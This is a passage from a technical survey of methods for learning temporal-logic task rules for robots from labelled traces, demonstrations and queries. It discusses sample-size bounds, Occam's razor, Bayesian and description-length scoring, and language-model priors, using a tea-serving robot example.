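| Any sequence of events | 44 | 44 | – |
| Simulated environments | 135 | 3 | 21 |

The 114 wrong rules that passed all 300 tests disagreed with the intended rule on at most 0.2% of random runs, so by the usual measure they would be at least 99.8% accurate. That may be enough to predict how a randomly moving agent will be judged. But a robot that plans its actions from one of these rules may break the intended rule on every run, if doing so saves time and the inferred rule allows it.

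### Neural networks and language models

Neural learners train a network instead of searching through formulas. *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (2021) trains its network on labelled traces and then converts it to a formula. Training stops when the converted formula classifies all the training traces correctly or after 3,000 rounds, so the final formula can misclassify some of those traces.

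That study compares neural and SAT-based learners by their accuracy on new random traces, which is closer to measuring recovery than time and size are. But when a SAT-based learner times out, its accuracy is recorded as 50%, the score of the formula "true". A low average can therefore mean that the learner returned wrong formulas or none at all. In one version of the test, 1% of the 1,000 labels are wrong. The intended rule contradicts those labels, so a learner that must fit every label cannot return it, however much time it has. Scarlet and the GPU learner can avoid this problem by accepting formulas that misclassify a small share of the traces.

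*End-to-End Learning of LTLf Formulae by Faithful LTLf Encoding* (Wan et al., 2024) presents a network whose learned weights translate directly into a formula. Wan et al. report accuracy up to 7% better than earlier methods. Given Roy and Huang's results, we can't infer from a gain in accuracy how many more rules the method recovers exactly.

Some measures even give better scores to the wrong formulas. *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) uses transformers and a related type of network, Mamba, to produce a formula that a given trace satisfies. Always answering "true" would score 100% on this criterion, so the study also measures distinctiveness, the share of other traces that do not satisfy the formula. A formula that just encodes the given trace gets a perfect score on both measures.

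Researchers who use language models usually start from a written requirement instead of traces, and they check the result more strictly. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) counts a translation as correct only if it is true of exactly the same traces as the known formula. Such a system can still fail because it misreads the request or the request leaves something out. A better search or a larger sample of traces would not change its score.

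Several of these systems use traces to choose between candidate formulas. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) obtains four candidates by running two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, at two randomness settings each. It converts the candidates to automata, finds traces of at most five steps on which they disagree, and has a panel of judges assess them. The method therefore cannot distinguish two rules that first differ at the sixth step.

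Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) let users accept or reject such traces. On five sets of real safety-critical requirements, their system's translation accuracy was 1.57 times that of earlier methods, and it reduced checking work by a factor of up to 10.8.

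## How many examples separate the right rule from its rivals?

If there are too few examples, the smallest formula that fits them may be the wrong one, and the person has to supply more examples because a better search does not help. The number needed depends on whether the examples are random, come from someone who knows the rule, or answer the learner's questions.

### The tea rule, one trace at a time

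Suppose an exact learner first sees only A = {t}{p}, which is acceptable, and C = {p}{t}, which is not. As before, t means placing the tray, p means pouring and s means spilling. The formula t is the only one-node formula that is true of A and false of C, so the learner infers that the robot must place the tray at step one.

The acceptable trace B = {}{t}{p} rules this out. Of the twelve formulas with two nodes, only not-p, "no pouring at step one", fits all three traces. The unacceptable trace D = {}{p}{t} rules that out too. Of the 75 formulas with three nodes, only F G p and G F p fit all four traces, and over finite traces both mean that the robot is pouring at the last step.

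The table continues the sequence. Each row adds a trace that the previous formula misjudges.

| Traces added | A smallest formula | Meaning | Next trace it misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| {t}{p} acceptable, {p}{t} unacceptable | t | Tray at step one | {}{t}{p} |
| {}{t}{p} acceptable | not-p | No pouring at step one | {}{p}{t} |
| {}{p}{t} unacceptable | F G p | Pouring at the last step | {t}{p}{} |
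| {t}{p}{} acceptable, {p}{t}{} unacceptable | not-p U t | No pouring before the tray | {t}{} |
| {t}{} unacceptable | F(t and X p) | Pouring one step after the tray | {t}{}{p} |
| {t}{}{p} acceptable | F(t and F p) | Pouring with or after the tray | {p}{t}{p} |

The fourth row needs two traces. With {t}{p}{} alone, not-p U t ties with F G not-t, which only forbids placing the tray at the last step. The second trace leaves the learner with the right ordering clause, not-p U t, but it loses this clause in the next row. The trace {t}{} is unacceptable because the robot never pours, yet the ordering clause is true of it. F(t and X p) then fits all the traces so far with five nodes, whereas adding "F p" to the ordering clause would take seven.

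After eight traces the formula is still wrong, because it lets the robot pour before the tray arrives as long as it pours again later. None of the eight traces contains a spill, so the seven-node formula "(not-p U t) and F p" fits them all, and it will fit any further spill-free traces that the person labels by the tea rule. An exact learner will therefore never return the 11-node rule from such traces, however many there are.

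### Each clause needs its own mistake

The same thing happens with any rule that joins clauses with "and". An exact learner keeps a clause only if some negative trace breaks that clause and no other.

Suppose every negative trace that breaks a certain clause also breaks another clause. If we delete that clause, the shorter formula is still true of every positive trace, because it has fewer conditions. It is also still false of every negative trace, because each one breaks at least one of the remaining clauses. The shorter formula is therefore consistent with the examples, and it is smaller by the size of the clause plus one "and". The original formula was not minimal, so an exact learner would not have returned it. If the original was the shortest way to write the rule, the learner cannot return the rule in any other wording either.

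The learner can keep "never spill" only if it is given a trace such as {t}{p, s}, in which the robot spills but does everything else right. The trace {p}{t}{s} also contains a spill, but it doesn't help because it breaks the ordering clause too. A trace that breaks only one clause is necessary for keeping that clause, but not sufficient. When given {t}{}, which breaks only "F p", the learner returned a different formula altogether.

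An experiment in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) shows how much of a rule a learner can leave out. A simulated agent had to complete and ship five orders. The learner had to distinguish one of four behaviours, each with its own fixed shipping sequence, from the other three. Describing a fixed sequence of five orders takes at least four ordering clauses, but most of the learned formulas had size 3. One specified only that the agent does not ship order 5 until a certain number of stacks is available, yet it classified the test plans perfectly. Camacho and McIlraith note that such formulas separate the target behaviour from the others without describing it.

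A rule with r clauses, none of which follows from the rest, therefore needs at least r negative traces. The tea rule needs three. A rule that requires ten subtasks in order, with none before its predecessor, has ten clauses. Nine of its negative traces can each swap two neighbouring subtasks, and the tenth can leave out the last subtask. The median Spectra application, with 29 requirements, would need at least 29 negative traces, and the largest would need 159.

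These numbers apply when someone picks the mistakes deliberately. If the mistakes occur by chance, collecting them takes much longer. Suppose each run breaks each of 29 clauses independently with the same probability. The most favourable probability is 1 in 29, which gives one broken clause per run on average. Even then, it takes about 300 runs on average until each clause has been the only one broken in at least one run. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, it takes about 4,100 runs.

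### How many random examples are enough

One general guarantee for random examples does not depend on the clauses. *Occam's razor* (Blumer et al., 1987) proved that a fast method for finding a nearly minimal consistent hypothesis is enough for learning in Valiant's sense (probably approximately correct). According to *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023), the original motive was that finding a truly minimal hypothesis is NP-hard for many classes of rules.

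The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* by Kearns and Vazirani (1994) gives a short proof for a finite number of rules. Suppose that labelled traces are drawn independently from a fixed source, and call a formula bad if it misclassifies more than a fraction ε of them on average. A bad formula agrees with one random trace with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m traces in a sample with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad formula fits the whole sample is at most the sum of these probabilities over all bad formulas.

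Counting labelled trees, as for exhaustive search, gives at most (4|Σ| + 20)^k formulas with up to k nodes, where |Σ| is the number of letters. The chance that a bad formula survives is therefore below δ if

m ≥ (1/ε) × (k ln(4|Σ| + 20) + ln(1/δ)).

For three letters, an error of at most 10% and 95% confidence, this gives about 307 traces for k = 8 and about 585 for k = 16. The exhaustive search showed that the formula count behind these figures is far too high, so fewer traces are enough. The last column uses the actual number of formulas over X, F, G, "and" and "or".

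| Largest size allowed | Traces by the formula above | Traces using the actual count |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 203 | 105 |
| 8 | 307 | 160 |
| 11 | 411 | 217 |
| 16 | 585 | 315 |

Doubling the size of the formula roughly doubles the number of traces needed. By the cruder count, if the smallest rule has 8 nodes and a heuristic learner never returns more than 16, about 280 extra traces make up for the difference in size. Finding the minimal formula can take exponential time. When examples are easy to collect, a formula somewhat larger than the minimum is therefore a good tradeoff, at least for predicting which runs the person will accept.

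With these figures, each additional node in the learner's formula requires about 35 more traces. If the formula grows by more than one node for every 35 traces, the bound gives no guarantee at any sample size. The memorising formula far exceeds this rate because it adds nodes for every trace.

The bound does not depend on the length of the traces, and it grows only a little with the number of letters. With 100 letters instead of three, an eight-node rule needs about 513 traces instead of 307, although the same change can make the search for the rule vastly slower. A rule of 144 nodes over ten letters, about the size of a typical Spectra application, needs about 5,900 traces. A machine that keeps records could plausibly collect that many, but nobody could find such a rule by exhaustive search.

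The bound also improves the guarantee for learning by elimination. For ten subtasks and 110 possible clauses, Valiant's analysis gave about 4,500 demonstrations for an error of 5%. Applying the same counting argument to the 2^110 possible subsets of these clauses reduces that to about 1,600.

### Demonstrations are not random examples

*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* lists two of the guarantee's assumptions, that the samples are free of noise and that they are drawn independently from one distribution. The guarantee also requires the learner to stay within a size limit set before seeing the data, and some formula within that limit must fit. The 10% refers to future traces from the same source as the sample.

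Human demonstrations break most of these assumptions. A person who sets the table the same way every evening produces the same example repeatedly, and 307 copies of a trace rule out no more formulas than one copy. Demonstrations are also few. Shah and colleagues' dinner-table study had 71 of them and about 200 million possible rules. Even if the demonstrations had been independent, the only guarantee would be that a rule fitting all 71 would reject at most 31% of further demonstrations.

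There may be no negative traces. Tumova and colleagues describe learning from good behaviours and "possibly also" bad ones. A person who serves tea well rarely spills, so suppose that one run in a thousand contains a spill and is otherwise correct. A learner that omits "never spill" but gets everything else right then has an error of 0.1%, well within the permitted 10%. The learner would need about 3,000 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such run. The bound is correct, but a learner can meet it without learning a clause about a rare accident.

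The guarantee also does not cover the runs that a robot plans for itself, because they come from a different source.

The guarantee also does not depend on short formulas being likely to be true. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) summarizes the argument for simplicity as the claim that simpler classes of hypotheses have better learning guarantees. The proof above uses only the number of candidates, so any list of equally many formulas, fixed in advance, would give the same guarantee, provided that some formula on the list fits the data.

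### When someone chooses the examples

Someone who knows the rule can do much better than random sampling by choosing examples that rule out its rivals. Could carefully chosen examples rule out every rival?

No finite sample can single out the right rule in full LTL over finite traces. Keinath-Esmail discusses classes of rules that are closed under exception lists, meaning that reversing how any rule in the class classifies a finite list of cases gives another rule in the class. LTL over finite traces has this property because a formula can describe a single trace exactly, including where it ends. For example, we can add "unless the run is exactly {t}{}{}{}{}{p}" to the tea rule. If the person never shows that run, the altered rule fits the sample as well as the original. Every finite sample leaves out some run, so it leaves rivals of this kind.

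The answer can change when formulas use fewer operators. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) determines which sets of operators allow each formula to be identified by a finite set of labelled traces, so that any other formula that uses the same operators and fits the traces has the same meaning. The operators considered include a strict one, written "later a" here, which is true if a holds at some step after the current one. With two or more propositions, six largest sets of operators allow this.

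| Operators | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| later, X, "and", "true" | later(t and later p): place the tray, then pour |
| F, "or", "true", "false" | F(t or p): place the tray or pour |
| F, "not", "true", "false" | not F s: never spill |
| F, later, X, "true" | X F p: pour at step two or after |
| X, "not" | X not-p: there is a step two, without pouring |
| later, "not" | not later s: no spill after step one |

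None of these sets contains "until", and none contains both "and" and "or". "Never spill" and "eventually pour" each belong to one of these sets, but the tea rule's ordering clause and the rule as a whole do not.

The top row shows how a finite sample can be enough. These formulas contain no negation, so they cannot forbid anything. A three-step trace in which every proposition holds at every step therefore satisfies a formula exactly when the formula looks no more than two steps ahead. Labelling that trace acceptable leaves only finitely many different formulas, and adding one trace for each wrong formula can rule them all out.

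Small changes in the operators can undo this. *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (Fortin, Konev and colleagues, 2022) considers the rule F(a and b), which says that a and b hold together at some step. A rival rule asks for a, then b, then a again, and so on, where each may hold at the same step as the one before. If the rival asks for more alternations than a trace has steps, the trace can satisfy it only by having a and b together at some step. So for any finite sample, a rival with enough alternations agrees with F(a and b) on every trace. With the strict "later" instead of F, four short traces can distinguish a rule of this kind from its rivals, if those rivals are single sequences of conditions linked by X or "later".

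Fortin and colleagues also find that the amount of data needed depends on the shape of the rule. For a single sequence linked by X and "later", the sample needs to grow only polynomially with the length of the rule. For rules that join several separate sequences with "and", it sometimes has to grow faster than any polynomial. So a person may find it easier to teach a robot one long sequence by examples than several sequences that it can interleave freely.

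The negative results concern individual traces. ten Cate and colleagues also allow patterns that stand for whole families of traces, in which a part can repeat any number of times. Three such patterns settle the ordering clause of the tea rule:

- Acceptable: any number of steps without pouring, then a step with the tray, then anything.
- Unacceptable: any number of steps without the tray, and then the run ends.
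- Unacceptable: any number of steps without the tray, then a step with pouring but no tray, then anything.

Every trace matches at least one pattern, so no rival rule with a different meaning can fit. A person who can state these patterns has nearly written the rule, though perhaps in a more familiar form.

A preference for small formulas also helps. The altered tea rule with its odd exception is much longer than the tea rule, so an exact learner would not return it. Ten Cate and colleagues show that, for a suitable learner, every LTL formula has a finite sample that leads the learner to the right answer, and further correct examples never change that answer. Suppose the learner tries all formulas in a fixed order, smaller ones first, and returns the first that fits. The sample then needs only one trace to rule out each formula that comes before the right one and differs from it in meaning.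 In practice, a single trace rules out many of these.

### Asking the person

Teachers may not know which wrong formulas a learner is considering, but the learner does, so it can choose the traces itself and ask for labels.

Camacho and McIlraith's learner proposes a formula, and a simulated teacher either confirms it or returns a trace on which it is wrong, much as in the table for the tea rule. The learner needed 5 to 11 traces for each of six small formulas, and "a U b" took seven. Their theorem guarantees only that the number of traces is at most exponential in the size of the formula. In tests on formulas with up to 11 nodes, the number grew linearly. But the teacher has to check whether a formula is right, and a person who cannot read LTL cannot do that.

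The teacher in Roy and Huang's method only labels traces on which two candidates disagree, so each label rules out at least one of them. The table shows the average number of labels, including those for ten random traces at the start, when traces could be any sequence of events. The last column gives the bound for random examples with the same number of candidates, again for 10% error and 95% confidence.

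| Nodes in the rule | Candidate formulas | Labels used | Random traces by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 10.6 | 83 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 11.4 | 99 |
| 5 | 56,000 | 15.7 | 139 |
| 6 | 536,000 | 18.6 | 162 |
| 7 | 3.9 million | 20.9 | 182 |

The questions also identified the rule exactly, rather than to within 10%. However, the comparison exaggerates the saving because the last column is a worst-case guarantee, while the number of labels is a measured average. For the shortest rules, the ten random traces had already ruled out nearly all the rivals.

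Such small numbers are possible because a good question can remove about half of the remaining candidates. Repeatedly halving 3.9 million candidates leaves one after about 22 questions. In simulated environments, the average fell to 12.5 labels, partly because many formulas agree on every run that can happen. In the taxi environment, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger and then deliver" are the same rule because a taxi cannot deliver anyone it has not picked up.

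For some rules, no question can halve the set of candidates. Suppose a door opens only if the robot enters the right four-digit code. With the digits as letters, the rule has ten nodes, but each wrong code the learner tries removes only one of the 10,000 possibilities. Roy and Huang's general bound covers this case, since it permits nearly as many questions as there are different candidate rules. A single demonstration by someone who knows the code identifies the rule. Demonstrations are therefore useful for finding a rare acceptable run, after which questions can help find out which of its features matter.

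The user can also describe a requirement in words. When Roy and Huang's learner used correct hints about the type of requirement to exclude candidates, it needed 10% fewer labels with unrestricted traces and 16% fewer in the environments. When the hints were wrong, it found the right rule in only 74 of 100 runs with unrestricted traces, instead of all 100, because it excluded the right formula and settled on another that fitted the labels. Wrong hints did no harm when the learner used hints only to change the order in which it compared formulas.

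The saving can be larger for long tasks made of known clauses. In the earlier example of ten subtasks, all of them required, 45 ordering clauses fit a single demonstration. The learner can swap two neighbouring subtasks and ask whether the new run is acceptable. The swap breaks exactly one clause, so the answer shows whether the rule includes that clause. If the whole order matters, the learner needs only nine questions, because the other 36 clauses follow from the nine that the answers confirm. If only some of the order matters, the learner needs at most 45 questions. If none of it matters, one question about the run in reverse order can remove all 45 clauses.

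With demonstrations alone, the person with the 90% habit needed about 60 runs to make false ordering clauses rare. The questions work even for someone who never varies the order, as long as they judge each proposed run correctly.

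## When is the smallest rule the wrong choice?

When a learner has seen only a few examples, several rules still fit, and its preference among them is its inductive bias. Most of the learners discussed so far prefer the smallest formula. There are good reasons for this preference, but they do not all support the same conclusion.

### Easy to read or likely to be true?

Small formulas are readable, few of them could fit the examples by accident, and they are too short to list them all. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) add in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* that a size limit guarantees that the search ends.

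The computer scientist Pedro Domingos pointed out in 1999 that "Occam's razor" covers two claims. One is that a simple rule is preferable because simplicity is useful in itself. The other is that a simple rule is more likely to be right about new cases. Domingos accepted the first and argued against the second as a general principle.

Readability supports only the first claim. It is a good reason to prefer the 11-node tea rule to the equivalent list of six clauses with 24 nodes. When two formulas differ in meaning, readability is not evidence of which one the person meant. Size is also an imperfect measure of readability. F G p has only three nodes, but a reader has to work out that over finite traces it means "pouring at the last step". Roy, Pote and colleagues also limit how deeply temporal operators can be nested, because people find heavily nested formulas hard to interpret.

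The other two reasons depend only on there being few small formulas, as the counting argument for random examples showed. So preferring small formulas can be a sensible precaution even if small rules are no more likely to be true than large ones.

### When every example is acceptable

When all the examples are positive, the smallest consistent formula is always "true", no matter how many examples there are. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, by Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, cites a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no learner can identify every LTL rule over finite traces from positive examples alone.

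They fix this by looking for a strict formula instead of a small one. One formula is stricter than another if it accepts only some of the traces that the other accepts. The user sets a maximum size n, and the learner considers all formulas up to that size that are true of every positive trace. It returns one of them, chosen so that none of the others is stricter.

The choice of n matters a great deal. Take the two acceptable tea traces {t}{p} and {}{t}{p} (t for the tray, p for pouring).

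| Maximum size in nodes | Formulas the learner may return |
|---|---|
| 1 | "true" |
| 2 | F t, F p, or "no spill at step one", among others |
| 3 | "never spill" or "pouring at the last step", among others |
| 51 | only a formula that accepts these two traces and no others |

If the maximum is low, the rule excludes almost nothing, and if it is high, the learner memorises the examples. The maximum takes the place of negative traces, but the user has to choose it without knowing how long the right rule is. In the row for three nodes, neither "never spill" nor "pouring at the last step" is stricter than the other, because each accepts traces that the other rejects, so the learner can return either.

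Roy, Gaglione and colleagues tested two versions of their learner on 12 common LTL patterns. For each pattern, they generated 10,000 positive traces of ten steps and allowed formulas with up to ten distinct subformulas. The faster version returned a formula at least as strict as the original for five of the 12 patterns, and the slower version for three. In the other cases, the learned formula accepted some trace that the original forbids. This can happen even when the original is within the size limit, because the two formulas may each accept traces that the other rejects. The faster version could also miss a stricter formula because it compared formulas only on traces of up to eight steps.

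The method also produced formulas from simulated drone flights. One means that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll, and another that the drone either glides throughout or never glides. Both are informative descriptions of how the drone flew, but positive examples alone cannot establish whether it *should* fly this way.

### Rules that explain a difference

Negative examples rule out the formula "true", but the smallest remaining formula may only separate the positive examples from the negative ones, as in Camacho and McIlraith's shipping experiment. Experiments by Roy, Pote and colleagues show which parts of a task are left out. Their examples are whole strategies for crossing a slippery frozen lake with two campsites (a and b) and several holes (h). The agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time, so even a good strategy sometimes fails, and the learned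 rule has to include a probability.

The learner goes through LTL formulas in order of size and calculates how likely each strategy is to satisfy them. It accepts a formula if every good strategy is more likely to satisfy it than any bad one, by more than 0.05. It then sets the required probability halfway between the lowest probability among the good strategies and the highest among the bad ones. If no single formula is enough, it combines several.

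| What the good strategies aim for | What the bad strategies aim for | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a and avoid holes | Reach a | Avoid holes, with probability above 0.76 |
| Reach a and avoid holes | Only one of the two | No hole before reaching a, with probability above 0.76 |
| Reach a and b and avoid holes | Reach one campsite and avoid holes | Reach a, with probability above 0.5, and b, with probability above 0.99 |

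Each learned rule correctly identifies what the bad strategies lacked, but the first and last make poor instructions. The first doesn't mention the campsite, because the bad strategies also reached it, so an agent could satisfy the rule by standing still. The last omits the holes. The middle rule covers both, because some bad strategies in that row neglect the campsite and others neglect the holes.

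In another test, the task was to reach a and then b, and the bad strategies were half-trained attempts at the same task. The learner inferred "reach b" from ten strategies and "reach a and reach b" from larger samples, but its rule never included the order. The smallest rule is therefore the right choice for explaining why one agent did better than another, but often the wrong one for giving a robot its task.

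### Size depends on the vocabulary

On the four tea traces from the beginning, F G p beats the intended ordering clause, not-p U t, because it has three nodes and the clause has four. If the logic had included "before" as a basic operator, with "t before p" defined as not-p U t, the clause would have three nodes (t, p and "before") and the two formulas would tie, even though the traces are the same. If the logic had also included an operator for "at the last step", F G p could be written with two nodes and would win again.

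Such a tie already occurs under published counting rules. Roy and Huang count a negated proposition as one node, as do Roy, Pote and colleagues. By that count, not-p U t has size 3, the same as F G p and F G not-t ("no tray at the last step"), which also fits the four traces.

Counting distinct subformulas instead of nodes can even reverse the order of two formulas:

| Formula | Nodes | Distinct subformulas |
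|---|---|---|
| (t or p) and not (t and p) | 8 | 6 |
| (not-p U t) and F c | 7 | 7 |

The upper formula is true when the robot does exactly one of t and p at step one. It has more nodes but fewer distinct subformulas, because t and p each occur twice.

A rule's size depends on the propositions as much as on the operators. If the robot's software reports "pouring without a tray" as a single fact w, the ordering rule can become G not-w, which has three nodes. The 40-node elevator rule from Dwyer and colleagues' survey would need only a few nodes in a logic that can count arrivals.

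Replacing "t before p" with its definition adds one node per occurrence, so a rule of about ten nodes grows by a few nodes at most. A formula that memorises a large sample can have half a million nodes, and no reasonable change of vocabulary would bring it close to the size of the short rule. Preferring small formulas is therefore reliable for rejecting memorisation, but not for choosing between two rules that differ by a node or two.

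### How a longer rule overtakes a shorter one

Bayes' rule offers a way to weigh size against strictness. The probability of a rule given the demonstrations is proportional to

(prior probability of the rule) × (probability of the demonstrations if the rule is right).

The prior can favour small rules. For the likelihood, suppose the person picks each demonstration at random from the N traces that satisfy the rule. Each demonstration then has probability 1/N, and n independent demonstrations have probability (1/N)^n. If two rules fit the demonstrations but one permits half as many traces, each demonstration doubles the stricter rule's likelihood relative to the other's. Shah and colleagues' likelihood follows the same principle but uses the number of clauses instead of a count of traces.

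In the tea example, three propositions and five steps give 8^5 = 32,768 possible traces. Suppose each additional node makes a rule's prior probability eight times smaller, which is close to the rate at which the number of formulas grows. To avoid multiplying very small numbers, the table uses minus their logarithm to base 2. The score is 3 × (number of nodes) + n × log₂ N, and the rule with the lowest score is the most probable.

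| Rule | Nodes | Traces permitted | 1 demonstration | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "true" | 1 | 32,768 | **18** | 153 | 753 | 3,003 |
| Never spill | 3 | 1,024 | 19 | **109** | 509 | 2,009 |
| Never spill, and no pouring before the tray | 8 | 682 | 33 | 118 | **495** | 1,907 |
| The full tea rule | 11 | 651 | 42 | 126 | 500 | **1,902** |

"True" is the preferred rule after one demonstration. "Never spill" overtakes it at the second, although nobody has shown the robot a spill. It takes 26 demonstrations to justify the extra nodes in the ordering clause, and 135 to justify those in "eventually pour". A real search would consider other formulas besides these four, but the table shows how evidence can favour a longer rule even when all the examples are positive.

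The scores rest on the assumption that the demonstrations are independent. If the person repeats the same five steps, a 35-node formula that permits only those steps scores 105 bits, however many times the person repeats them. By the tenth repetition, it scores better than all four rules.

### The shortest description of the examples

The score in the table is also the length in bits of a message that encodes the demonstrations. The message first states the rule, at three bits per node, and then identifies which of the N permitted traces occurred, at log₂ N bits per demonstration. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, selects the rule that makes the whole message shortest, whereas choosing the smallest formula minimises only the part that encodes the rule.

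The principle is common in symbolic regression, the search for equations that fit numerical data. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) shows that the most probable equation is the one that compresses the data best. Both parts of the message are in the same units, which fixes the trade-off between simplicity and fit. The choice still isn't objective, because, as *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) points out, the description length is equivalent to a Bayesian probability with one particular prior, which users may replace with their own.

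In *Learning Temporal Properties from Few, Positive Examples*, Göbl (2023) used the principle to learn LTL rules without a maximum size. Göbl's program generates 5,000 random formulas, adds their subformulas, keeps those that fit the positive traces, and ranks them by size and by how many traces they permit. Part of the test used nine of Roy, Gaglione and colleagues' 12 patterns. From only 50 traces of ten steps, the best score for finite traces ranked the original rule or an equivalent one first for all six patterns that require something never to happen or always to hold, but it found none of the three that require something to happen. In this version, a finite trace satisfies a rule if some continuation of the trace would satisfy it. "Eventually a" is therefore true of every finite trace, so it looks no stricter than "true".

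The results also depended on how Göbl scored size. With a score of 1 divided by the size, "true" was among the five top-ranked formulas for two of the less strict patterns, and the correct rule did not appear in the ranking. Göbl concludes that strict and permissive rules need different scores, which is a problem for a user who doesn't yet know the rule. One likely reason is that these scores count the permitted traces only once, not once per demonstration. Extra traces can then eliminate formulas, but unlike in the table for the tea rule, they don't strengthen the case for a stricter formula that fits.

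### How surprising is the demonstration?

Counting traces treats every sequence of facts as equally easy to produce. About 97% of the 32,768 sequences contain a pour somewhere, so "eventually pour" needed 135 demonstrations. A real robot that moves at random would hardly ever pour tea. If it did so in one run out of 1,000, each demonstration would provide about ten bits of evidence for this clause, so a single demonstration would outweigh the clause's nine bits.

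Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use this idea to avoid the answer "true". They look for formulas that the demonstrator violates less than a random agent would in the same environment. They base the size of a violation on how many steps one would have to delete for the rest of the run to satisfy the formula. "True" fails this test because random behaviour satisfies it equally well. They treat the formula's complexity as a separate objective and use a genetic algorithm to search for good compromises between the two objectives.

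Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, derive a probability for each rule. Let q be the probability that random actions satisfy the rule, and r the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy it. They exclude rules with r below q, because the demonstrator should do at least as well as chance. For the others, the probability of the rule is approximately proportional to

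exp(n × [r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q))]).

If every demonstration satisfies the rule, the formula reduces to (1/q)^n. It also allows for mistakes in the demonstrations. Suppose random actions satisfy one rule in 1% of runs and another in 0.1%, and there are five demonstrations. If all five satisfy the easier rule and only four satisfy the harder one, the harder rule is still about eight times more probable.

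This score does not depend on a rule's size. Among rules that fit the same demonstrations, the strictest always scores highest, so only the list of candidates prevents memorisation. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues used a list of 930 rules, all built from a small grammar.

The test took place on a grid with lava, water, drying tiles and charging tiles. The known rule was that the robot must reach a charger and avoid lava. From five demonstrations, the program inferred in about 95 seconds that the robot must also dry off after touching water before it recharges. This condition has ten nodes when written as a formula. A search for the smallest addition to the known rule would have added nothing, because the known rule already fitted the demonstrations. The program starts with the strictest rules and skips any rule that explains no more demonstrations than a stricter one, so it calculated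 q for only 172 of the 930 candidates.

A fixed list of candidates is a serious restriction. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, search through all automata over the tile colours and bring size back into the score:

size + θ × surprise.

Surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the demonstrations, and θ sets its weight, which was 1 in the experiments. The probability comes from a model of a demonstrator who tries to follow the candidate rule. In the experiments, this demonstrator succeeds about 80% of the time, if the environment allows it, and otherwise acts as randomly as possible.

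In one demonstration, the agent slips into the water, visits a drying tile and then heads for the charger. If the rule were only to avoid lava and recharge, this detour would be surprising, because the agent had a more direct path. The automaton for that rule has three arrows, not counting those that stay in the same state, and the automaton that includes drying has six. The three extra arrows are worth adding if they make the demonstration more than e³ (about 20) times more probable.

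The learner finds such automata by generating its own negative examples. It looks for a run whose label, if reversed, would make the demonstrations less surprising. Here, marking the direct path to the charger as unacceptable would explain the detour. The learner then finds small automata that fit the new labels and repeats the process. When it was given information about the lava and the charger in advance, it found a probable automaton from one unfinished demonstration in fewer than six rounds. Without that information, it learned the drying rule from two complete demonstrations, but some other parts of the automaton were wrong.

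The evidence in a demonstration depends on where it took place. When a person carries tea around a carpet, the path suggests a rule about carpets only if the shortest route crossed the carpet. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues note that if a hazard never appears in the workspace, the learner cannot discover that it should avoid the hazard unless it has strong priors or other information.

### Priors from people and language models

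A prior can depend on something other than size. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* describes a prior based on how operators are combined in practice. Equations rarely contain a sine inside another sine, for instance, so an equation that does should have a low prior probability even if it is short.

Pattern surveys provide similar information for task rules. In Dwyer and colleagues' survey, 245 requirements had the form "whenever a happens, b happens then or later", and 26 had the form "a happens at some point". With ten propositions, there are 90 ways to fill in the longer template and ten to fill in the shorter, so the survey has about 2.7 requirements per possible formula for the longer template and 2.6 for the shorter. A prior based on these frequencies would make a longer formula, with five nodes, about as likely as a shorter one, with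 two. The prior in the tea example, which divides by eight for each node, would make the longer formula 512 times less likely.

A language model can supply a prior for rules that no survey has counted. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) does this for computer programs. The method prompts a language model with input-output examples, samples programs from its answers and gives each a weight. The model's distribution before any questions serves as the prior. For household tasks, such a prior might favour "never spill" even without a demonstration, because people so often take it for granted. But a rule missing from the sample gets no weight, however well it fits.

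The person can also explain what the examples mean. In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) consider the trace {p}{p}{p}. It fits "always p" and "eventually p", which are the same size, at two nodes each. It also fits "p at each of the first three steps". Gupta and colleagues argue that the designer's explanation is a better guide than Occam's razor for choosing among such rules. Their tool gives the explanation and the traces to a language model, then uses the resulting formulas as templates for a search that improves the fit. In 12 of 17 case studies, the tool produced better formulas than the language model alone.

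The search step is necessary because language models make mistakes that are easy to overlook. In one example, a designer explained that whenever users log in, they stay logged in until they log out or the session expires. ChatGPT wrote a formula beginning with "eventually" instead of "always". That formula is true of any trace with a step where nobody logs in, so it barely constrains what happens after a login.

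In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) use the language model only to judge whether particular sequences of tiles are acceptable. It can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The task uses the same grid with lava and water, but the written instructions leave out the drying rule. The method for analysing surprising demonstrations supplies further labels. The learner still returns the smallest automaton that fits all the labels, but the instructions and demonstrations have already ruled out many of the small automata that are wrong. Allowing the language model to answer "unsure" greatly improved the results. Without that option, it often expressed uncertainty in its reasoning and then guessed, and the learned automaton included conditions that neither the instructions nor the examples supported.

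## Do people themselves favour simple rules?

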